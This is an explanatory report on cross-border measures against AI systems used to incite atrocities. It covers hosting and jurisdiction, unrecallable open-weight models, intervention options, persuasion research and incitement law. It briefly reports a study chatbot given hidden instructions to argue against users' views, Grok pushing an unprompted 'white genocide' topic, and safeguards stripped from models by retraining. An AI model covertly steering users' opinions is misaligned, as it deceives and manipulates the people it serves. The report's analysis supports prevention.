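# Acting across borders against AI systems used to incite mass atrocities

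## What would it mean to act against an AI system in another country?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system running in one country can write posts, clone voices and produce videos for an audience in another. If someone uses it to incite mass killing, outsiders who want to stop it face a legal and political problem, because the people in danger, the computers and the person giving the instructions may all be in different countries. No treaty specifically addresses this situation. Three older sources might supply the authority to act: the Responsibility to Protect (R2P), a political commitment that United Nations (UN) members made in 2005; the law against incitement; and internet companies' practice of removing harmful accounts and content.

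The state at risk is the one whose population faces the violence. The host state is the one where the AI system runs, and an acting state is one that wants to stop or restrict the system from outside. The operator is the person, group or government that uses the system to produce or spread the incitement. One state can hold two of these positions. If a government uses its own servers at home to incite violence against its own minority, its country is both the host state and the state at risk. A state at risk that tries to stop a foreign system is also an acting state.

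### Atrocity crimes and incitement

Atrocity crimes are genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres uses the term this way in *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), taking the four acts from the 2005 summit text that contains the responsibility to protect (R2P). International law does not define ethnic cleansing as a separate crime, but the acts involved regularly amount to one of the other three.

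Incitement means urging others to commit mass atrocities. The Genocide Convention makes one form of incitement an offence. That form is direct and public incitement to genocide, which means publicly calling on others to commit genocide with intent to destroy the targeted group. Much hateful speech does not meet this definition.

Global Issues' *Guterres calls for action as hate speech spreads across new platforms online* (2026) reports a September 2026 speech in which Guterres linked hate speech to atrocity crimes and named AI among the technologies now used to promote it. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) lists protective uses of the same technologies, such as documenting early warning signs and monitoring human rights. Disabling an AI service may therefore also take a tool away from people trying to prevent a massacre.

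### The parts of an AI system

The term "AI system" refers loosely to several things with different owners. An operator sends a request through an application. A service passes the request to hardware that calculates an answer from the model's weights. The operator then posts the answer on a platform where the audience will see it.

| Part | What it is | Who controls it | Where it may be |
|---|---|---|---|
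| Model weights | The numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers | The developer, until it publishes them; then anyone with a copy | Wherever a copy exists |
| Computing hardware | The chips and servers that run the model | A data centre company, a cloud company or a private owner | The host state |
| Service | The software that receives requests and returns answers | The developer or a cloud company; on a private machine, the operator | Usually with the hardware, though the company may have its seat elsewhere |
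| Application | The chatbot, website or script built on the service | The operator or a software firm | Any country |
| Platform | The social network or messaging app that carries the output | The platform company | Often a foreign company, with users in the state at risk |
| Operator | The person, group or government giving the instructions | Itself, or a government that directs it | Any country, including the state at risk |

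More than one state may claim jurisdiction over the same server. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists the country where the data centre stands, the home country of the company that runs it and the country of the users whose data it holds. The researchers gathered public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. US companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, a rough proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share by value was 56%. These are first estimates. The data stop in 2024, and the researchers could not identify who ran the facility for 53% of the projects. They also warn that a claim of jurisdiction is not the same as control. Whether a government can actually cut off a user in a foreign data centre depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation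 and agreements between states.

A small number of countries host most of the world's advanced AI capacity, and many have little or none, according to a worldwide census of public cloud equipment cited in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026). An at-risk state with little or no capacity may have no hardware on its own soil to switch off, in which case it depends on a foreign government or company to act.

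### Three arrangements

What outsiders can do depends largely on how the operator gets access to a model. Often the operator is a customer of a company that sells access to the model and keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. Every request passes through the company's service, so the company can keep records, and if it finds that the operator is breaking its terms of use, it can block answers and close the account.

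In October 2026, OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, reported two influence operations that had used it, one from Russia and one from Iran, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the Russian operation as a covert campaign across Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The operators worked through a fake research centre whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. The campaign was political propaganda and did not call for atrocities, but it shows how widely an operation can be spread, with operators in Russia, an AI company in the United States and an audience in Latin America. OpenAI closed the accounts under its own rules.

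Banning an operator's account does not necessarily stop the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI banned the account, but the user's reports also described the operation running Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines.

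The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, whether on a rented server or a private computer. A cloud company can end the server contract if it finds out what its customer is doing, but a model on a private computer has no hosting company that could cut it off. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes a Russian influence network that generates its material with models it runs itself, which are uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from the US company Meta.

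SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives some idea of how widely people run such models. Working with the firm Censys, SentinelLABS's security researchers spent 293 days scanning the internet for publicly accessible machines running Ollama, a free program for using AI models on one's own hardware. They found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. About a third were on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another third on home and telecom networks; the researchers could not identify the type of network for nearly a fifth. The count includes every exposed machine, whatever its purpose, and misses any that an operator has hidden. A stranger can send requests to an exposed machine without a password and leave the owner to pay for the electricity, so the "host" of an incitement campaign could be a household in a country with no connection to the conflict.

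The remaining arrangement is a system that a government runs or pays for. At the end of 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that worked with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, to interfere in that year's US election. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the centre built its own server for AI tools to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block it. The GRU helped pay for the server, the rent on the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites. A government can do all this with an open-weight model, so it may use the same technology as a private group. The difference is who could order the system shut down. When the government that pays for the system also rules the territory where it runs, any complaint to the host state goes to the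 government behind the system.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it by shutting down its service, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw every copy. The developer and download sites can delete the files they host, but copies on other people's machines will keep working. Those copies need no connection to the developer and send it no information. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight AI, states that developers cannot recall these models. SentinelLABS similarly concludes that no central action could turn off all the machines it counted.

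Developers can try to build the protection into the weights by leaving harmful material out of the training data or training the model to resist tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major developers have begun to do this, but that people can disable the safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. It adds that researchers still struggle to measure how well the defences work against real attackers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest and asks for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation.

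Open-weight models are also not far behind closed models, whose weights companies keep to themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that led the open-weight field, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best from the United States. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Even a much longer lag might not matter for propaganda, since the CopyCop network uses descendants of a 2024 model.

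One response is to block dangerous models before release or outlaw them afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues for banning models that fail safety assessments. Ordinary users download models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. The article concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities, and proposes international cooperation, particularly with China, to fill the gap. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Open models also have benefits. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, on the OECD's AI policy site, mentions that hospitals and governments can run them locally when their data is too sensitive to share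 with an outside company. A ban on new releases would also not stop an incitement campaign that already has a copy of a model.

### The possible measures

A state can act in several ways, listed here in rough order of intrusiveness, meaning how far each overrides the host state's authority and how much damage it can do.

1. A request to the company. A government, a UN body or a private group reports the misuse, and the company decides under its own rules whether to close the account or remove the content.
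2. A request to the host state. The acting state asks the host state to investigate and to use its own law against the operator or the server's owner.
3. A block at home. The acting state orders network companies on its own territory to cut access to the service or the platform. This shields its own public, which is little help if the intended audience lives somewhere else.
4. A removal order with effect abroad. A court or regulator orders a company within its reach to delete content or disable a service in other countries too.
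5. Sanctions or limits on computing. The acting state freezes the operator's property, forbids its own citizens and companies to deal with the operator, or cuts off the supply of chips and cloud services. The US measures against the Moscow centre blocked its property in the United States and barred most dealings with Americans.
6. A cyber operation. The acting state enters or overloads the server without the host state's consent, to interrupt the system for a time or to erase it.
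7. Armed force. The acting state, alone or with others, physically destroys the server, the data centre or its power supply.

The order is only approximate, because a wide embargo on computing could hurt far more people than a cyber operation that takes one machine offline for an evening.

Requests to a company make most sense when the company hosts the model. If an open-weight model runs on a private machine, the acting state needs the host state's help or has to consider a cyber operation. If a hostile government runs its own system, the acting state may have only sanctions and harsher measures left. Working through the platforms that carry the output can avoid some of these obstacles, because the output still has to reach an audience. By the ChatGPT user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within its first few days, and they could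 do so whichever model had written the posts.

### Lawful, legitimate, effective

Whether a measure is lawful depends on international law and on the domestic law of the states involved. Lawfulness does not settle whether the measure is legitimate, that is, whether the people it affects and other governments have good reason to accept that this particular actor should decide. A measure can be both lawful and legitimate and still not work.

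Even the mildest measure, closing a customer's account, raises all of these issues. The company is normally within its contractual rights, but the people whose news and arguments pass through its service never chose it as a judge, and someone may be sending it false complaints. The user in the Takaichi case described an effort to provoke the Chinese dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then file thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI found in November 2025 that X had restricted Hui's account, but could not confirm that the reports were the cause.

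At the other end of the list, the answers can differ more sharply. If a state wipes a server abroad, the operator may need only a few hours to load the same weights onto another machine, and the state will have entered foreign territory to little effect. But those hours could matter a great deal if killers were waiting for instructions, and an operation that saved lives might still have been unlawful.

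## What does AI add to incitement, and does cutting off the channel reduce violence?

The case for disabling an AI system depends on whether AI makes incitement more dangerous and whether cutting off the source reduces deaths. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from other settings. Experiments on AI persuasion deal with lawful politics in peaceful countries, and the best-known studies of media and mass killing are about a Rwandan radio station in 1994.

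### What AI changes

The most obvious change is that AI makes inciting material easier to produce. Kalliopi Mingeirou of UN-Women, quoted in Global Issues' *Hate speech is ‘first step down the path of dehumanisation’* (2026), said that abusers can now make deepfakes "faster, cheaper and with less technical skill". She was talking about abuse of women, but the same tools can produce fake footage of a massacre. Simple software has long been able to post one slogan from thousands of accounts. A language model can also word each post differently and answer replies, so the accounts look less like copies of one another.

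Models can also write in many languages, so an operator needs fewer fluent writers. This could matter a great deal in languages that few platform moderators read, although models tend to write less well in languages with little training text. The evidence so far comes from widely spoken languages. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* (2026), a report from the UNESCO Chair on Data, Media and Society at the University of South Carolina, traced fake accounts on X that posted in Arabic, English, Persian, Turkish and French. Many ran for long periods, which the report describes as a possible sign that X enforces its rules less strictly outside English.

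Tailoring messages to the individual seems to matter less than many people feared. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both increased persuasiveness more than personalisation or a larger model did. The methods worked by filling conversations with factual claims, and when they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. That loss of accuracy would not deter an operator who doesn't care whether the claims are true.

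Fabricated images and voices may be closer to what incitement has traditionally relied on. In 1994, the Rwandan station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the country's Tutsi minority. A content analysis cited in *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) found that RTLM's most common inflammatory statements included reports of atrocities by Tutsi rebels. Such reports present killing as self-defence. RTLM's presenters could only describe an atrocity, but someone today can use AI to produce a video of one or clone a commander's voice to give an order.

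Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) write in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that AI-generated extremist content often escapes moderation because the rules target well-known names and slogans or direct incitement. Much of this content never openly calls for violence.

### How far AI can persuade people

In the experiments, persuasive chatbots had large effects on people who talked to them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, designed a field experiment to test whether people would have such conversations in ordinary life. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

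One group kept the ordinary chatbot for another eight weeks. A second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

That one conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point on a five-point scale, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034 standard deviations, a twentieth of a point. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

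The hidden campaign had so little effect largely because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, but 40% had still seen no mention of it by the end. A chatbot that forces a subject into the conversation risks putting its users off, as Grok did in 2025 when it raised a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in chats about baseball. Someone spreading incitement through posts and videos would have less trouble, because these reach people who never asked for them. But seeing a post in a feed is different from having a seven-minute conversation, and the larger effects come from conversations.

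Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament, using their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something neutral.

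The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. Factual information changed attitudes most and increased signing least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The finding about signatures is more relevant to incitement, which often aims to turn existing hatred into action. A study that measured only opinions could miss that effect.

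Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to more demanding behaviour. They also paid people to take part. Killing a neighbour, by contrast, is dangerous, and most people have strong moral objections to it. Researchers can't run an experiment to see whether a chatbot would overcome those objections.

War could also make persuasion more effective than it is in these studies. Danning (2018) points out in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that propaganda can increase violence without changing anyone's beliefs, for instance by telling people who already want to attack that the authorities won't punish them. And if the other group might really be planning a massacre, ignoring a warning about it can seem riskier than believing it. British petition-signers faced neither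 situation, so the experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a war.

### AI-made material in Sudan's war

Some of the clearest documented cases come from Sudan. The national army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The RSF captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, and in February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found that the RSF's operations there bore the "hallmarks of genocide".

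Fact-checkers have exposed several fabricated atrocity videos. One showed hundreds of hands sticking out of the ground, supposedly of people buried alive. Thompson (2026) reports in *FAKE Video Of Hands Sticking Out Of The Ground* that a detection tool rated it 81.6% likely to be AI-generated, and that many of the hands were malformed in a way typical of AI images. The evidence is stronger for another video, which showed a mother and child cowering before the shadows of two armed soldiers. Miller (2025) reports in *Video Of Soldiers Menacing Mother And Child NOT Real Sudan Conflict Image* that the person who first posted it labeled it AI-generated the next day.

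A lot of false material needs no AI. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, describes people passing off photographs of starving or abused children as Sudanese, although many come from other African countries. Both sides in Sudan's war spread falsehoods. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan’s digital war* (2026) says disinformation is killing civilians. That may be true, but proving that a video is fake doesn't show whether anyone attacked someone after watching it.

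The fakes also circulate alongside real evidence. The German broadcaster DW rejected a claim that a video showed the RSF terrorising a mother and her children, but said the RSF had committed atrocities. Fabricated videos can make it easier for perpetrators to dismiss genuine ones. After images posted by RSF fighters led to accusations that the group had killed 460 patients and staff at a hospital in El Fasher, the RSF dismissed the allegations as "narratives".

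The organised campaigns on X allow a rough comparison between AI and older methods. In the weeks after the capture of El Fasher, *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* counted about 19,000 automated or closely coordinated accounts promoting six hashtags, including "Life Returns to El Fasher". Together, these drew more than 91 million impressions (the number of times posts appeared on a screen). A separate network of about 50 personas used AI-written text to argue with journalists, activists and ordinary users. It drew about 137,000 impressions, and many of the people the personas approached accused them of being bots. The evidence that this network used AI is its stock phrases and unnatural wording, which are good clues but not proof.

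So the cruder network got over 600 times as many impressions. Impressions only measure reach, and a few replies to an influential journalist might have more effect than a thousand ignored hashtags. Still, disabling the AI system behind the 50 personas would have left nearly all of the campaign running.

Most of the messages the report describes from these two networks also weren't incitement. They praised the RSF, blamed the army for the famine and presented a city that had just suffered a massacre as recovering. A longer-running network did carry what the report calls eliminationist rhetoric, but the AI technique the report lists for it is generating profile pictures. The report's main concern is that such campaigns drown out warnings and confuse people about who is responsible, which could delay a response. That harm is serious, but a power to act against incitement would not obviously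 cover it.

Outside Sudan, some AI-made material comes closer to open calls for violence. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* examined 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts, nearly all from June 2025 onwards, which together had more than 30 million views. About a fifth contained violent rhetoric against Jews that was tied to events in the news. CyberWell campaigns against antisemitism and chose the posts itself, so we can't infer from them how common such content is. But some posts that glorified or incited violence had hundreds of thousands or even millions of views before platforms removed them.

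### How much killing did RTLM cause?

The Rwandan genocide is the most studied case of mass media and mass killing. At least 500,000 Tutsi died between April and July 1994. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had founded the year before, told its listeners that the government wanted Tutsi dead and wouldn't punish the killers. An international tribunal later convicted its founders, but a conviction for incitement doesn't establish how many people killed because of the broadcasts.

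Yanagizawa-Drott tried to measure this using Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals in a fairly random pattern. Two neighbouring villages might be much alike except that only one could receive RTLM. He calculated the share of each village with reception and compared it with the number of residents whom local courts later prosecuted for genocide crimes. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for individual violence.

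Villages with better RTLM reception had more perpetrators, and participation was 12–13% higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so radio in general is unlikely to be the explanation. Nationwide, RTLM is estimated to have caused about 10% of participation, or 51,000 prosecuted perpetrators. This is not an estimate of deaths.

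The station seems to have had its greatest effect on the militias. He estimates that it added about 6,000 militia members in places that could hear it and another 16,000 through neighbouring villages, probably because listeners recruited others. Together they make up more than a quarter of all militia prosecutions. The remaining 29,000 or so perpetrators he attributes to the station make up about 7% of those prosecuted for individual violence.

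The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued that people exaggerate the role of radio. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he notes that the genocide was nationwide but RTLM's signal probably didn't reach the whole country, and that the areas with reception don't match those where the killing began first. The timing also weakens the case for radio's influence, because most of the killing happened in April but most of the inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. However, the surviving recordings are incomplete, so some of the worst early broadcasts may be missing.

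Straus also drew on a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Of those who answered, 85% said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Perpetrators may not understand or admit their own motives, and the officials who recruited them may themselves have been listening to RTLM. The 15% who said radio had led them to take part were more likely to have led the killing and to have committed more of it. Straus concludes that the effect was "marginal but real", and he kept to that view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after the 10% estimate appeared.

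Danning challenges the estimate more directly, arguing that reception at home is a poor measure of who was listening. People carried radios to the fields, gathered where the signal was good and passed on what they had heard. In one account, a militia member listened from the roof of his shop every morning and then climbed down to tell everyone the news. Danning also reran the statistical model without the radio data. The full model correctly predicted which of two randomly chosen villages had more perpetrators 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the model without radio data.

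This weakens the estimate but doesn't refute it. An influence responsible for a tenth of participation might add little to a model's predictions when villages differ in many other ways. And if people in villages with poor reception were hearing RTLM anyway, the comparison could understate the station's effect as easily as overstate it.

The most recent re-analysis, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), used new data on both radio coverage and participation in the violence. Areas that could receive RTLM were more likely to see violence begin immediately, but they did not have significantly more participants overall. The researchers suggest that the broadcasts helped bring together the first group of killers in a place, after which the violence spread by other means.

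The studies disagree about the 10% figure. They agree much more that radio worked mainly by encouraging and coordinating a minority who then recruited others face to face. Existing attitudes also seem to matter. Danning cites a study of Nazi radio which found that antisemitic propaganda increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong and reduced them where it had been weak.

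### What happens when the channel goes dark

RTLM kept broadcasting until the rebels won the war, and no outside power jammed it, so we can't know from Rwanda what silencing it partway through would have done. A study of Germany comes closer to answering this question. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees there between 2015 and 2017. They used posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany to track anti-refugee feeling from week to week, and compared towns where people used Facebook a lot with similar towns where they used it less.

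When anti-refugee posts increased, attacks rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use. During major Facebook outages this difference largely disappeared, and local internet failures had a similar effect. Local tensions don't cause technical faults, so the study gives fairly good evidence that social media caused some of the attacks.

It is less clear how well the result would apply to a mass atrocity. The attacks in Germany were mostly the work of individuals or small groups, in a country whose police were trying to stop them. An outage also cuts off all of Facebook, including the local groups and private messages people might use to plan an attack, so we can't tell from one what would happen if a company removed only the hateful posts. And the outages were too short for anyone to move to another platform.

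Deliberate internet shutdowns look much less promising. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak found that shutdowns in India tended to lead to more violent protest. He argues that peaceful demonstrations need much more coordination than riots, so a blackout hinders them more. In Syria, Anita Gohdes found in *Pulling the Plug* (2015) that government shutdowns coincided with more killing by the state. Neither result proves that the shutdowns caused the violence, because governments often cut the internet when they expect violence or are about to start it themselves.

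Studies of mobile phone coverage also have mixed results. Those Danning reviews link better coverage to more collective violence in Africa, but to fewer insurgent attacks in Iraq and less violent conflict in Myanmar. Phones can help a militia gather, but they can also help families escape and witnesses report its location.

A blackout may help spread the rumours it is meant to stop. The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports blames the lack of reporting on the ground for much of the false information about the war, according to a UNESCO statement in the African Arguments article *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*. Cutting off a whole population would leave even fewer people able to check a claim.

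### What an intervener could expect to achieve

RTLM was Rwanda's most popular station when most people there got their news only from radio, and the government organising the killing backed it. If RTLM caused about 10% of participation, as the Rwandan estimate suggests, a single AI system competing with many other sources would probably have a smaller effect. Disabling that system would reduce participation by even less if the operator moved to another machine or went back to recycled photographs and simple bots.

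A small percentage can still mean many lives. In Rwanda, a tenth of participation was tens of thousands of perpetrators. Shutting down an AI system might slow recruitment, make an attack harder to coordinate or give people time to flee, but an intervener should not expect it to stop a planned massacre.

Cutting off a system is most likely to reduce violence when it is sending operational information, such as the names and hiding places of victims, to people who are ready to attack. In and around Kigali, the Rwandan capital, attacks followed RTLM broadcasts that named people and places. The tribunal's judgment listed only about ten such cases, but they show the link between a message and a killing most clearly. General hatred spread over months is much harder to connect to a particular attack, and switching off its source won't undo what the audience has already absorbed.

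If the main effect of a broadcast is to set off the first attacks, as Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues suggest, a measure that takes a month to approve may come too late. In Rwanda, most of the killing was over within about a month. But acting early also means acting on weaker evidence that the messages will lead to violence.

The effect also depends on which part of the campaign an outsider targets. In Sudan, removing the 19,000 accounts that pushed the hashtags would have reduced the campaign's reach far more than disabling the model that wrote replies for 50 other accounts. The AI system is the better target when it does something the operator can't easily replace, such as running persuasive conversations with thousands of potential recruits at once.

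## When does speech count as incitement under international law?

International law defines incitement narrowly, and much of the AI-made material from Sudan's war would fall outside the definition. A state that relies on the law against incitement to act across borders would first have to show that the messages it wants to stop meet that definition.

### The elements of the offence

The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as killing, or one of four other acts, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Article III makes direct and public incitement to genocide punishable in its own right, but the Convention does not define "direct" or "public". Explanations of these terms come mostly from the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, which the UN Security Council set up in 1994.

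The tribunal's first trial judgment, in 1998, concerned Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of the commune of Taba. In April 1994, Akayesu spoke to more than 100 people who had gathered around the body of a young militia member. He urged them to unite against the accomplices of the Inkotanyi, a name for the Tutsi-led rebels. After hearing a linguist explain how Rwandans used the term at the time, the judges found that the crowd took Akayesu to mean Tutsi in general, and that he knew they would. They convicted him of genocide and incitement.

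The judges in *Akayesu* decided whether incitement was public by asking where the speaker spoke and whether the audience was selected or limited. A speech to a crowd in the street and a radio broadcast are both public. The states that drafted the Convention considered covering private incitement but left it out. In *Kalimanzira* (2010), the tribunal's appeals judges overturned an incitement conviction based on words to people at a roadblock, noting that earlier convictions had all involved much broader audiences.

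Incitement is direct if it calls on people to commit genocide. A vague suggestion is not enough, but a euphemism can be, because the test is whether the intended audience immediately understood what the speaker meant. Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan politician, told a rally in November 1992 that Tutsi came from Ethiopia and would go back there by way of the Nyabarongo River. People at the rally knew that killers had thrown the bodies of Tutsi into the river during earlier massacres. Mugesera later moved to Canada, where the Supreme Court held in a 2005 deportation case that the speech was incitement to genocide.

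The speaker must also want to provoke the audience into committing genocide, and must personally intend to destroy the group. A broadcaster who repeats murderous slogans only to attract listeners would not be guilty of this offence, even if the consequences were predictable. Few people announce such an intention, so courts infer it from what the speaker said, did and knew.

The offence is complete once the speaker has made the appeal, even if nobody acts on it. Mugesera, for example, gave his speech some 17 months before the genocide began. Because a prosecutor does not need to prove that the radio station RTLM caused any killing, the dispute over how much it caused matters less in a criminal court than to someone deciding whether to jam a transmitter. Listeners' later actions can still be useful evidence of how they understood the message.

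### The line between hate speech and incitement

The tribunal dealt with RTLM in *Nahimana* (the "Media Case"). The defendants were two of the station's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and Hassan Ngeze, who edited the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. The trial judges convicted all three of incitement in 2003. In 2007, the appeal judges upheld the convictions in part and distinguished more sharply between incitement to genocide and other hateful speech.

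The appeals judges wrote that hate speech often precedes or accompanies a call for genocide, but only the direct call is the offence. Speech that incites discrimination or violence does not qualify unless it calls for one of the acts that make up genocide. RTLM's broadcasts had spread ethnic hatred before April 6, 1994, when attackers shot down the president's plane and the mass killing started, but the judges did not find it proved that these broadcasts directly called for genocide. They did find this proved for broadcasts after that date. In one from June, a presenter said that the enemy would be exterminated because they belonged to a single ethnic group, and told listeners to recognise them by their height and the shape of their noses.

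This approach makes prevention harder, because months of broadcasts can prepare an audience for killing without any one of them qualifying as incitement to genocide. By the time the calls become explicit, the killing may already have begun. The judges had a reason to keep the definition narrow, since states drafting the Convention had rejected proposals to cover hateful propaganda more generally, partly because they feared for freedom of expression.

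On appeal, the judges also overturned Barayagwiza's conviction for incitement and upheld Nahimana's only because he had failed to stop his staff from making the later broadcasts. They found that he still had control over the station, partly because he had ended its attacks on the commander of the UN peacekeepers after a French diplomat complained. He was therefore guilty of incitement even though he had not spoken the words himself. A person who runs an AI propaganda operation is in a somewhat similar position, although Nahimana's subordinates were people who could themselves commit crimes.

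### Human rights law covers more speech

The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a much wider rule. Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The advocate need not intend to destroy a group, and the harm can be far less serious than genocide. But the article only sets out what each state's own law must contain and does not create an international crime. A state can comply by imposing civil penalties. Some states have refused to accept the article in full, including the United States, where many of the largest AI and platform companies have their headquarters. It ratified the Covenant with a reservation protecting its constitutional guarantee of free speech.

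A rule this wide is easy to abuse, since governments can describe almost any criticism of a religion or an ethnic majority as hatred. Experts convened by the UN human rights office tried to limit this danger in the Rabat Plan of Action, which they adopted in Morocco in 2012. For criminal cases, they proposed a high threshold with six factors:

- the social and political context at the time;
- the speaker's position and influence over the audience;
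- intent, for which negligence or recklessness is not enough;
- the content and form of the speech, including how direct it is;
- its extent, including how public it was and how many people it reached;
- the likelihood of harm, including how soon it might happen.

The Plan requires a reasonable probability that the speech would lead people to act against the target group, but the harm does not have to occur.

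Some of these factors are harder to assess when the messages come from an AI system. A speaker's influence normally depends on who the speaker is, but a network of invented personas has no real speaker for the audience to know. Its operator may give it authority by cloning the voice of an army commander or a trusted preacher. A court that looks at one post at a time may also underestimate the extent of the speech, because an operator can spread a single message over thousands of differently worded posts, each with few readers. Assessing the campaign as a whole would make more sense, though that requires evidence that one operator is behind it.

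Most people would probably find the Rabat factors a better guide than the genocide offence to whether a message is dangerous. They include imminence and reach, which matter a great deal for preventing an attack. But the experts wrote them to restrain governments from punishing speech, which makes them a weak basis for acting abroad. If speech meets all six, a state may punish a speaker over whom it already has authority, but it gains no new authority over a speaker or a server in another country.

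### Incitement to other atrocity crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes incitement a separate offence only for genocide. Publicly urging soldiers to torture prisoners, or villagers to drive out their neighbours, is an ICC crime only if someone does it or tries to. The ICC can then prosecute the speaker for soliciting or inducing that crime. The commitment governments made under R2P is wider, because it includes preventing the incitement of all four atrocity crimes.

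Courts have convicted speakers in this way for crimes other than genocide. In 1992, the Serbian politician Vojislav Šešelj gave a speech in the village of Hrtkovci calling for the expulsion of its Croats, many of whom then left. Appeals judges at the successor to the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him in 2018 of instigating deportation and persecution, which are crimes against humanity. They had to establish that crimes took place and that his speech had contributed substantially to them.

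Speech can also form part of the crime of persecution, which means severely depriving people of their rights because of the group they belong to. In 1946, the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Julius Streicher, publisher of the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, of persecution because he had called for the extermination of Jews while the Nazis were carrying it out. In *Nahimana*, the appeals judges accepted that hate speech could contribute to persecution when it accompanied other serious crimes, but did not decide whether hate speech alone could ever be enough.

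| Rule | Speech it covers | Does a crime have to follow? | Whose intent or aim matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention, Article III(c) | Public and direct calls for genocide | No | The speaker must intend to destroy the group |
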